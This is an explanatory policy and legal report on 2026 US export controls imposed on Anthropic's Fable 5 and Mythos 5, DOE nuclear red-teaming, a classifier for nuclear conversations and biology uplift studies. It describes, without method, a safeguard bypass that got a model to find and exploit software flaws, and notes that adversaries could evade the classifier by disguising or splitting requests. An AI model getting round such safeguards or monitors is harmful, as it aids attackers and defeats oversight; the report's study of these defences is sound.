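Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with filters against dangerous cybersecurity requests, and gave Mythos 5 to a small group of organizations in Project Glasswing, its program for defensive security work. Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government before the launch and received approval to release it, according to a person close to the company cited in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story published by Dawn.

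Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit one. Amazon told the administration what they had found. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at President Trump's direction, called Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and warned him that a letter was coming, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

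The letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It was an "is informed" letter, the type of notice BIS had sent Nvidia about chips, and it required Anthropic to get a license before exporting either model to any country or releasing it to any foreign national, including the company's own employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane.

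Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available. A US official told Axios that Amodei called Lutnick back that night after realizing the order effectively meant taking the models offline, and that Lutnick said this was the goal.

David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the bypass could make Fable 5 work as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It said the flaws were minor, already known, and within the reach of other public models. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

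Anthropic later published some support for its position in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the demonstration could reproduce it. If these results are right, the order kept nothing in Amazon's report from foreigners. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they covered only the examples in that report. They cannot show how much more a determined attacker might have got from Fable 5 with the same method.

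Officials also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). This reportedly referred to a South Korean telecommunications company. An export control suits that concern better than it suits a flaw in the public model's filters.

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where they met officials from Commerce, the Treasury, the White House and NSA almost every day. The company first argued that it had already solved the problem. CAISI and NSA disagreed, according to the official who spoke to Axios, and Anthropic made more changes. It trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though the filter also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

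Lutnick partly lifted the order on June 26. Anthropic could give Mythos 5 to more than 100 approved American companies and agencies, including their foreign employees, and its own foreign employees could use the model again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the approved list "at any time". The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place.

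On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring public access the next day. The withdrawal letter recorded three commitments by the company: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Lawyers at Spencer Fane note that the detailed terms are secret and that Lutnick set no criteria for a new order.

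Anthropic has gone further in its own published promises. It has promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to assign staff and computing power to help with the tests. By September, Lutnick was telling an interviewer "We trust Anthropic" and "They've done what we asked", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

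### Whether a prompt from Ohio or Paris causes an export

The order's legality depends largely on what Anthropic sends to a user. Sending a model out of the United States would be an export, and releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country would be a deemed export. US permanent residents are not foreign persons under these rules.

Commerce's case is strongest for Anthropic's own foreign staff. If an Indian engineer on a work visa is given access to the weights of Mythos 5 in San Francisco, that is probably a release of technology to India, because the weights are nearly the whole working model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, says that export controls apply most clearly to the weights. He also points out that such a control could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

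A deemed export requires a release, and BIS explained in 2016 that a release must actually reveal technology, so potential access is not enough. If a French engineer on a work visa in Columbus, Ohio, asks Fable 5 to correct a spreadsheet formula, the engineer sees the corrected formula but not the model's weights, design or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore concludes that calling this exchange a release of the model is "a considerable stretch".

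An AI model's answer might sometimes be an export. The export regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, which could include detailed instructions for making a controlled product. If Fable 5 gave a French engineer such instructions, Anthropic might have exported them to France. It would need a license only if the rules restricted that information for France and nobody had already published it.

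This theory, which Rozenshtein discusses, avoids the problem of release because the user plainly receives the answer, but it does not fit the order well. Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and named no controlled product that their answers would help someone make. Most answers have nothing to do with such products, so the government would have to argue that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from the rest.

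The deemed export rule applies only inside the United States, so for a user in Paris, Commerce has to show that Anthropic sent the model abroad. If the company had sold her a program to run on her own laptop, delivering it would have been an export. Fable 5 sends only its answer to Paris. If Anthropic ran the model on a server in Frankfurt, it would have exported the weights when it copied them there, but her prompt would still not move them to France.

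BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing supports this distinction. Its opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 applied the same reasoning to software that customers use remotely, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026. The House had also passed the bill on remote access in January, which further suggests that BIS lacked this power.

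Commerce's best reply is that unlimited access allows distillation, in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Although a single answer reveals almost nothing about Fable 5, millions can reveal enough to imitate some of its abilities. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign developers of copying its models this way. On this view, unlimited access gives away part of the technology even though the weights are never transferred.

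*Harvard Law Review* answers with a comparison to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. A skilled person can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from the deemed export rule. This answer is good for the engineer in Ohio but weaker for the user in Paris, because sending object code out of the country is an export. Even for the user in Paris, distillation would justify limits on bulk use or on particular customers much better than a ban on everyone's ordinary questions.

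Under the rules as BIS had explained them, a prompt from Ohio or Paris probably did not cause an export of Fable 5, though the question was new. Since 2024, courts have had to interpret unclear statutes themselves, without deferring to the agency that administers them, so Commerce could not count on a judge to accept its reading.

The November 2026 rule on rented chips leaves the matter unsettled because it does not cover people who only query an American developer's model.

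### Authority, due process and speech

Even if access is an export, Commerce needs legal authority to require a license for it. Lutnick cited two provisions. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act on emerging technologies essential to national security, which Commerce had apparently never used this way. The section allows interim controls and mentions informing a person that a license is required, which helps Commerce because that is what Lutnick did.

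But the section applies to technologies that the government has identified through a process involving several agencies and public comment. In a letter published by the Office of Representative Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed the required process. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and that "is informed" letters did not require it, according to S&P Global (2026). He is right that such letters normally skip the review that license applications get, but that does not settle whether Commerce could use this section for a technology it had not first identified.

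The second provision lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. The risk was plausible because a model that finds software flaws would interest any intelligence agency. Commerce could also argue that Anthropic did not know who its users were, so an agent of one of those countries could open an account anywhere.

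That argument has to justify a very broad order, which covered every foreign national in every country. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that BIS has usually sent "is informed" letters about particular transactions, such as chip sales to named Chinese buyers. The risk from Chinese military intelligence is a weak reason to require a license for a nurse in Canada if the company could screen its customers instead. BIS has a separate power to stop Americans from providing services to military intelligence agencies in China and certain other countries. Using that power would have avoided the dispute about exports, but it could not have supported a worldwide ban.

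Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued in Washington on June 23 to overturn the order (The Next Web, 2026). The American company had employees in Canada and had built its product on Fable 5. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5*, 2026). Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which gave the government a strong argument that the court had nothing left to decide.

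Export controls are difficult to challenge in court because Congress exempted them from the statute that people normally use to challenge agency decisions. A plaintiff can still argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking a person's property without due process, which usually includes notice, an explanation and a chance to respond.

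The closest precedent is probably *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014). President Obama had ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the government should have given the company notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it, even though the case involved national security. Anthropic could have made much the same complaint, since it said the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern.

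Commerce could reply that the government may act first in an emergency and hear objections afterwards, and that it met with Anthropic almost daily after the order took effect. This defense is reasonable if the bypass was as dangerous as Sacks said. It is much weaker if other public models could do the same work, because acting within hours would then have prevented little harm. Customers such as Legion had even less chance to respond, since they learned of the order only when the model disappeared.

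The speech argument starts from *Bernstein*, in which the judges concluded that source code was speech because programmers read and discuss it. A model's weights are billions of numbers that no person can read in the same way, so they resemble object code, which the *Bernstein* opinion did not cover. The model's answers have a stronger claim to protection, because they are ordinary text and Americans have a constitutional right to receive information. Foreigners abroad generally cannot claim that right, but the shutdown also cut off American users.

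The government could argue that it was regulating the model as a tool for breaking into computers, not for the ideas it expressed. In 2010, the Supreme Court accepted a restriction on speech for security reasons when it upheld a ban on giving expert advice to foreign terrorist groups. But that law covered only coordinated help for named groups, while Lutnick's order covered answers on any subject to any foreigner. Commerce could also argue that the order never barred Anthropic from serving Americans, but Lutnick reportedly said the goal was to take the models offline, which would make that defense harder.

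Sanctions usually rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which has an exception for books, films and other informational materials. If Commerce had relied on that law, it might have had to contend with this exception, which Legion argued covered Fable 5 and its answers. The Export Control Reform Act has no identical exception, but its regulations exclude published software and information. *Harvard Law Review* considers this exclusion a plausible defense for Anthropic. The defense is doubtful for the model itself, because Anthropic let the public use Fable 5 but never let anyone download it.

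### What Commerce and the developers want

Commerce presents the order both as a response to one risk and as a warning to other companies. Kessler told the House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, which he said was CAISI's responsibility. When a congressman asked what would make the next developer cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal". Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed ten days before the letter, sets up voluntary testing before release and disclaims any mandatory licensing. The testing is less voluntary if companies have reason to expect a letter from BIS when they decline it.

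Anthropic objected to the procedure rather than to the government having power over releases. In an essay that same month, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside testing showed unacceptable risks, with protection against political favoritism. The company wanted Congress to create a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also argued that no developer can yet prevent every bypass, so treating any narrow bypass as grounds for withdrawal would stop almost all new models.

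Anthropic has proposed a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is, and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would rate a bypass by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill an attacker needs, and how easily others can find it. A published scale would help Commerce explain why one model needs a license and another does not. But the companies would be writing the standard officials use to judge them, so CAISI would need to test it independently.

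OpenAI faced a milder form of control in the same weeks. At the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 on June 26 only to a small group of approved partners. OpenAI called this a short-term step toward wider release but said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers", CNA reports.

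Altman's distinction is useful because choosing customers has drawbacks. Officials may favor large American companies over smaller ones, and allies must wait for a decision in Washington before they can use the same model to defend their own systems. European officials complained of this dependence during the shutdown. But limited access lets defenders repair their software before attackers get the model, which is why Anthropic had restricted Mythos before the government intervened.

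Fear of political motives made the process harder to trust. The administration had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in 2026 after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the June order as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. This does not prove that Lutnick acted to punish Anthropic, and the quick settlement is some evidence that he did not. But outsiders had no good way to tell, because the letter was private and no standard had been published.

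Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest that BIS could instead publish a temporary control that describes the models of concern by their technical characteristics, so that every developer could see whether its model was covered. This would treat companies more equally than private letters do, but BIS would still have to explain why remote access to a listed model is an export.

### The reporting and customer identification proposals

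The Biden administration planned to learn about powerful models while developers were still training them. Commerce proposed two rules in 2024 to carry out parts of Executive Order 14110, but neither became final.

| | Large training runs | Foreign cloud customers |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | September 2024 | January 2024 |
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act | International Emergency Economic Powers Act |
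| Who would report | American companies that train large models or own large computing clusters | American cloud companies, also on behalf of their foreign resellers |
| What would trigger a report | a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second with networking above 300 gigabits per second | a foreign customer's training of a large model that could help with cyberattacks |
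| When | every quarter | generally within 15 days |

The first proposal would have required a company to notify BIS if it had passed a threshold or planned to within six months. BIS would then have asked about the training, the security of the weights and red-team test results. BIS expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies. BIS did not propose to approve or reject their models.

Companies had already sent Commerce such reports under the executive order, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). The proposed rule would have made the reports regular.

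The Defense Production Act lets the government collect information about industries that national defense depends on. BIS had long used the act to survey manufacturers, and the bureau argued that the military would need reliable AI models and had to know what American companies could produce. This argument was fairly strong for information on computing clusters and the security of weights, but weaker for tests of dangers that had little to do with military supply.

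The second proposal would have required cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, much as banks do. They would have collected and checked each customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses, and certified their procedures to Commerce each year. The proposal added reports on AI training to this system. Commerce planned to set the technical conditions for a report separately. The executive order's interim threshold was again 10^26 operations, on a cluster large enough to meet the order's other conditions.

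Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, before Commerce had finished either rule. The revocation removed the presidential instruction behind the reporting proposal but did not change the Defense Production Act. The customer identification proposal was also based on an earlier order about foreign hackers' use of American cloud services, which Trump had signed on the last full day of his first term. That order remained in force, so Commerce could have completed most of the rule but did not.

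BIS took up part of the idea in its November 2026 rule on renting chips. Exporters must now keep records of how a foreign data center checks its customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule applies to exports and to transfers of chips abroad, so it apparently does not cover a Chinese company that rents the same chips in a US data center. The 2024 proposal would have required the American cloud company to identify that customer and report a large training run.

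## Nuclear, chemical and biological expertise at the Department of Energy

AI companies can test their models' hacking ability on their own, but they cannot fully test whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, because federal law makes the correct answers secret. The Department of Energy's weapons laboratories have those answers, along with staff who hold security clearances and computers approved for classified work. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) therefore tests models for nuclear risk, a task President Biden formally gave it in a 2024 national security memorandum. The laboratories also study chemical and biological weapons, where much more of the relevant knowledge is public.

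### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 calls secret nuclear information Restricted Data. The definition, given in the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Officials have declassified nearly all the information in the last category since the 1950s, although read literally it would cover every nuclear power station. Under *42 U.S.C. § 2162*, the department must keep reviewing the rest and release whatever it can publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security".

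Congress created a separate classification system for Restricted Data, as the National Research Council's *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (1995) explains. Information that fits the legal definition is secret from the moment anyone produces it, and stays secret until the government removes it from the category. Most other government information becomes secret only when an authorized official concludes that its release would harm national security, and the official normally sets a date when the secrecy ends. According to the Department of Energy (2018), the Atomic Energy Act gives the department authority over Restricted Data throughout the government, so even the Pentagon has to follow the department's rules.

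These rules complicate every stage of a test. An evaluator needs questions about the real obstacles to building a weapon, but a list of those obstacles is itself sensitive. If a model confidently describes a design, the company's staff cannot tell whether it would work, and a weapons scientist who told them could be disclosing Restricted Data. Hiring a retired weapons designer does not help, because the duty of secrecy lasts for life. Storing the results is also difficult, because a correct answer may have to be kept on a classified computer.

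The law is less clear about a model that works something out from public sources. The definition of Restricted Data does not depend on who produces the information, and the government has applied it to private citizens. In 1979 it persuaded a judge to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that the journalist Howard Morland had pieced together from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar material, so no appeals court decided whether the ban was constitutional. In 2001 Energy classified parts of a uranium enrichment process that a private Australian company had invented. On the department's reading of the law, a developer whose model explored weapons design on ordinary computers might create Restricted Data without having seen any.

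### The weapons laboratories

The Department of Energy inherited its nuclear knowledge from the Manhattan Project, the American program to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. The Army opened Los Alamos, in New Mexico, in 1943 to design the bomb, while plants in Tennessee and Washington State made the uranium and plutonium. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over in 1947. In 1952 it opened a second design laboratory at Livermore, California, to compete with Los Alamos. Sandia, in Albuquerque, engineered the parts that turn a nuclear device into a usable weapon. All three laboratories became part of the department when it was created in 1977.

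The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests between 1945 and September 1992, and Congress then suspended testing. Since then the laboratories have had to judge whether aging warheads still work without detonating them. They simulate the weapons on supercomputers and check the simulations against records of the old tests and against new experiments, such as X-raying mock warheads that cannot produce a nuclear explosion. Each year the laboratories' directors report on whether the weapons are safe and reliable and whether the country needs to resume testing. The staff learn from this work which problems are hard and which mistakes would ruin a design, and they need the same knowledge to grade an AI model's answers.

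Livermore also ran an early version of what AI evaluators now call an uplift study. In its Nth Country Experiment, which began in 1964, the laboratory asked three physicists with new doctorates and no access to classified information to design a nuclear weapon from public sources. By 1967 they had a design that the laboratory considered credible. The experiment had no control group and its participants were unusually able, but it was good evidence that secrecy alone would not stop a competent team from designing a bomb.

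The laboratories' biology research grew out of the nuclear program. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted to know how radiation damages genes, so it paid for genetics research, and in 1986 Energy began planning what became the Human Genome Project. The same skills were also useful against biological weapons. In 1998 Los Alamos researchers reported several strains of anthrax in tissue from people who had died in a 1979 outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials had blamed contaminated meat, but a natural outbreak would be unlikely to involve several strains. Los Alamos and Livermore later built an air-monitoring system to detect biological attacks, which officials used at the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City. Livermore also analyzes samples for the international organization that enforces the ban on chemical weapons.

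### Exports of nuclear know-how

Much valuable nuclear knowledge, such as how to run a fuel plant efficiently, is not secret. Energy controls exports of this knowledge under Part 810 of its regulations, which NNSA administers. Part 810 covers unclassified technology and assistance, including training and advice. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses exports of reactors and fuel, and Commerce handles dual-use equipment.

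The regulation sorts activities into exempt, generally authorized and specifically authorized, according to National Law Review. Sharing public information is exempt. A generally authorized export needs no advance approval, but the company usually has to report it. American companies can send certain technology to 51 destinations on these terms, according to the Department of Energy (2026). The department's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2025) added the Philippines and Singapore in November 2025, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright added Thailand in April 2026. Exports to other countries, including China and Russia, need specific authorization from the secretary and the State Department's agreement.

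Part 810 has its own deemed export rule, under which an American reactor company may need authorization before it shows controlled designs to a foreign engineer in its own office. NNSA's guidance is partly for employers in that position. The Department of Energy had regulated such transfers for decades but did not spell out the rule until *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2015), the first comprehensive update of Part 810 since 1986.

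Part 810 may fit AI services better than the rules Commerce used against Anthropic. Commerce had to argue that Anthropic exported its model whenever a foreigner typed a prompt. Part 810 also restricts assistance to foreign nuclear programs, so Energy could look at the help a foreign plant received without having to show that any model weights had been transferred. If a reactor company trained a model on its own unpublished designs and let engineers in China question it, the answers could well count as controlled assistance. The case is much weaker for a general chatbot that repeats textbooks, because Part 810 exempts public information.

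### NNSA's classified tests

In 2023, Executive Order 14110 required Energy to build tools for evaluating nuclear, chemical and biological threats from AI. Energy and Commerce signed a memorandum the next year that let NIST and its AI Safety Institute draw on the laboratories' experts and equipment. According to the Department of Energy's *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), the two departments planned to run classified evaluations of models' chemical and biological risks and to use Energy's testbeds, facilities for trying out AI systems. President Trump's revocation of the order removed the requirement to build the tools but did not stop NNSA from testing models whose developers agreed.

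NNSA had begun testing Anthropic's models in April 2024. Its staff red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet, trying to draw dangerous nuclear information out of it, and then tested the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The tests took place in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. Amazon supplied the classified cloud. WIRED's *Anthropic Has a Plan* reports that NNSA went on to test successive Claude models in the same environment and sent Anthropic feedback.

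Moving the model into a classified system removes most of the obstacles that Restricted Data creates. NNSA's experts can ask classified questions and check the answers against what they know, while Anthropic's staff see only the findings that NNSA has cleared. But the company has to trust the government with a working copy of its model, which some developers may not want to do.

Neither Anthropic nor NNSA has published the models' test results, so the public does not know whether Claude gave useful help with a weapon or only repeated information found in an encyclopedia. After a year of testing, Anthropic and NNSA decided to build a tool for detecting dangerous nuclear conversations. This is mild evidence that NNSA took the risk seriously, although it might have wanted the tool as a precaution regardless of the results.

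### The classifier for nuclear conversations

The tool, which Anthropic announced in August 2025, is a classifier, an AI system that sorts text into categories, as a spam filter does with email. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes it as a way to distinguish a scientist asking about reactors from a spy looking for weapons secrets.

NNSA could not give Anthropic its secret questions. According to Anthropic, NNSA instead used its red-teaming to write a list of warning signs that separate weapons development from ordinary talk of nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and kept it at a classification level that allowed sharing with the company. Anthropic built the classifier from this list. Because it did not want to give NNSA its users' conversations, Anthropic tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial prompts, some harmful and some benign, which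 it generated using examples from NNSA. NNSA checked whether the scores matched the correct labels, and Anthropic adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

In the published test the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the benign ones. It labeled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. These figures also reveal roughly what the test contained. Every error was a missed harmful prompt, so if *h* is the share of prompts that were harmful,

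*h* × 5.2% = 3.8%,

and *h* is about 73%. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300. With 300, about 219 would have been harmful and only 81 benign. A classifier that makes no mistakes on 81 benign prompts could still have a true false positive rate of nearly 4%.

That uncertainty matters because almost nobody who asks Claude about nuclear physics is building a bomb. Suppose that 100 of every million nuclear conversations are dangerous and that the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would catch about 95 dangerous conversations and flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right. The 96% accuracy figure is a poor guide to this problem, because a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate on the same conversations.

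The classifier did produce false alarms once Anthropic began running it on a portion of Claude's real traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing those events. Anthropic then used a second system that summarizes groups of flagged conversations together, which gave enough context to show that these were harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This is encouraging, but those prompts were deliberately alarming, and a careful adversary would disguise the purpose of a request or split it into many innocent-looking questions. Anthropic has given no detection rate for real traffic, which would be hard to calculate because nobody knows how many dangerous conversations the classifier missed.

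Anthropic offered to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build frontier models. The forum now has a program on nuclear and radiological threats that covers evaluations, safeguards and the ways people might misuse a model, according to its *AI-Nuclear Workstream*. Developers can choose whether to adopt a classifier, and someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without one.

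The Department of Energy is also a customer of the companies whose models it tests. Anthropic lists both the classifier and the introduction of Claude at Livermore among its past projects with the department. A laboratory that relies on a model has good reason to want it safe, but may also be reluctant to publish bad news about its supplier.

### How much a chatbot adds to nuclear risk

Many experts doubt that language models make much difference to nuclear proliferation. The basic science is about 80 years old, and North Korea built its bomb without language models, as WIRED's article points out. The Nth Country physicists needed only a good library for their design. Obtaining enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium is harder. Making either takes industrial plants, specialized equipment and usually years of work, all of which inspectors and intelligence agencies look for.

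NNSA may also be testing models for knowledge they could not have learned. Developers train models mostly on public text, which should contain few real nuclear secrets.

NNSA's supporters can answer that a model might still combine scattered public facts or work out a missing step, and that this becomes more likely as models get better at mathematics and simulation. They can also point to users who already have nuclear material or could get it. A government with a small enrichment program might need help with engineering and with buying parts discreetly, and a group that had stolen material would already have passed the main barrier. The Frontier Model Forum also warns of attacks on sites that process nuclear or radiological materials, which would not require building a bomb.

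The doubters are probably right about individuals, almost none of whom could obtain the nuclear material. It is less clear whether they are right about governments. A model that saved a weapons program a year of engineering mistakes would matter, and only people with access to Restricted Data can judge whether a model could do that. Testing costs little compared with the rest of NNSA's work, so even a small risk justifies it. But the fact that the government's best-known tests concern nuclear weapons doesn't mean these weapons are the most likely way for a chatbot to contribute to mass killing.

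### Biological risk and the Los Alamos pilot

Biology has no equivalent of the material barrier. Pathogens occur in nature and can multiply, and much of the equipment for handling them is ordinary laboratory equipment. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that the main obstacle for an untrained person is often a lack of practical skill. An experienced biologist learns over years how a healthy culture looks and what to do when a step fails, and written instructions leave much of this out. It is still unclear whether an AI model can teach these skills.

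In July 2024, Los Alamos National Laboratory and OpenAI announced a study to measure how far GPT-4o, a model that could see and speak, helped experts with standard laboratory tasks. The published study tested novices instead. Early volunteers found the video and voice features distracting, and the model's instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button on machines that had none. The researchers switched to o1, an OpenAI model that works through problems before answering, and participants typed their questions.

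Ten Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience took part. The researchers randomly assigned five to use o1 and the internet, and five to use the internet alone. Each had about three days to put a supplied piece of DNA into harmless *E. coli* bacteria, grow the bacteria and get them to produce proinsulin, the substance from which the body makes insulin. An instrument then tested for proinsulin. Participants who failed could try a second time.

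| Result | Internet only (5 people) | o1 and internet (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Finished every step on the first attempt | 1 | 3 |
| Finished every step within two attempts | 3 | 4 |
| Instrument confirmed proinsulin | 2 | 3 |

The group with o1 did better on every measure, but the groups were tiny. If o1 made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in its favor about 26% of the time for the first attempt and 50% of the time for the confirmed product. The researchers also helped people who got stuck, which makes the second attempts hard to interpret. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the results consistent with uplift but say the study was too small for statistical significance. Los Alamos National Laboratory's newsletter article *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) was less careful, stating that the findings "show ways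 AI can uplift the skills of novice actors".

The pilot was more useful for learning how to run such studies. Most people without o1 finished the task, so it was too easy to reveal a large benefit from the model. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest making it harder with time limits, missing ingredients or mislabeled samples, and dividing it into independent parts so that people who fail one can still attempt the next. They also noticed that people had the most trouble applying the model's advice to real equipment. Developers might therefore limit misuse by having models refuse to give detailed instructions for certain laboratory equipment, although this would also inconvenience many students.

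Their advice to give up on statistical significance is less convincing. They argue that researchers should instead describe in detail how people use the model, because people vary too much and results are too hard to measure. Such descriptions help explain why a model is useful, but a government deciding whether to restrict a model also needs to know whether the effect is real. A larger trial from outside the Energy laboratories has since shown that researchers can test this.

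That trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), followed 153 novices for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. It again compared people who had AI models and the internet with people who had only the internet, this time on laboratory tasks related to making a virus. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the core series of tasks, which is not a meaningful difference. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, so the trial does not rule out a modest benefit. Participants had only four hours of training before they began, and people with more practice using the models might have benefited more.

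Tests done on a computer gave very different results. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87. On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

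The two kinds of result are compatible, because a model can give the right procedure while its user spills the sample or misreads an instrument. A high score on written questions therefore probably overstates how much a novice could do in a laboratory with the model's help. But both laboratory studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and neither measured the benefit to a trained biologist, who already has the practical skills and might gain more from the model's answers.

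Developers can do much of this testing without Energy because a lot of dangerous biology is unclassified. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic used tests developed with private organizations, including SecureBio, Deloitte and Dyno Therapeutics. The model scored 0.59 on virology questions that included images, compared with an expert average of 0.221. Anthropic judged that the model did not exceed the capabilities of its earlier Mythos 5, so it ran only automated tests and held no trials with people. It also did no dedicated red-teaming for chemical weapons.

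The laboratories are still better placed to run tests that need classified knowledge of past weapons programs or involve materials a private contractor is not allowed to handle. In 2024, the Departments of Energy and Commerce planned classified chemical and biological evaluations for this purpose, but neither department appears to have published any results.

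## Computers, data and AI research at the national laboratories

The nuclear weapons program also gave the Department of Energy its supercomputers. Weapons designers needed to calculate how a bomb would behave before they built one, so from the 1950s Los Alamos and Livermore bought or built many of the fastest computers in the world. Other scientists wanted to use such machines too. In 1974 the department's predecessor opened a center at Livermore where fusion researchers around the country could run calculations remotely. The center has since moved to Berkeley and now serves thousands of scientists.

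Two later events made the program much bigger. The end of nuclear testing in 1992 left the weapons laboratories dependent on simulation, and in 2002 Japan built a computer about five times as fast as the best American one. In 2004 Congress told the department to develop leading machines and open them to researchers from universities, companies and government. Oak Ridge and Argonne now run computers open to these researchers, while Livermore's largest machine is used mainly for classified weapons work.

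### The Exascale Computing Project

An exascale computer performs at least a billion billion (10^18) calculations per second. The Energy Department wanted one that used about 20 megawatts, but a 2008 study for the Pentagon found that foreseeable technology would need far more. Existing scientific programs would also have run badly on it, because most were written for ordinary processors rather than graphics processors (GPUs), which do thousands of simple calculations at once.

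The Exascale Computing Project, which ran from 2016 to 2024 and cost about $1.8 billion, dealt with both problems. The department paid six chip and computer companies $258 million to develop better processors, memory and networks, and the companies had to cover at least 40% of the total cost. Laboratory and university researchers rewrote scientific programs for GPUs and built a shared collection of software. The target for 11 of these programs was a 50-fold improvement over their performance on the best machines available when the project began.

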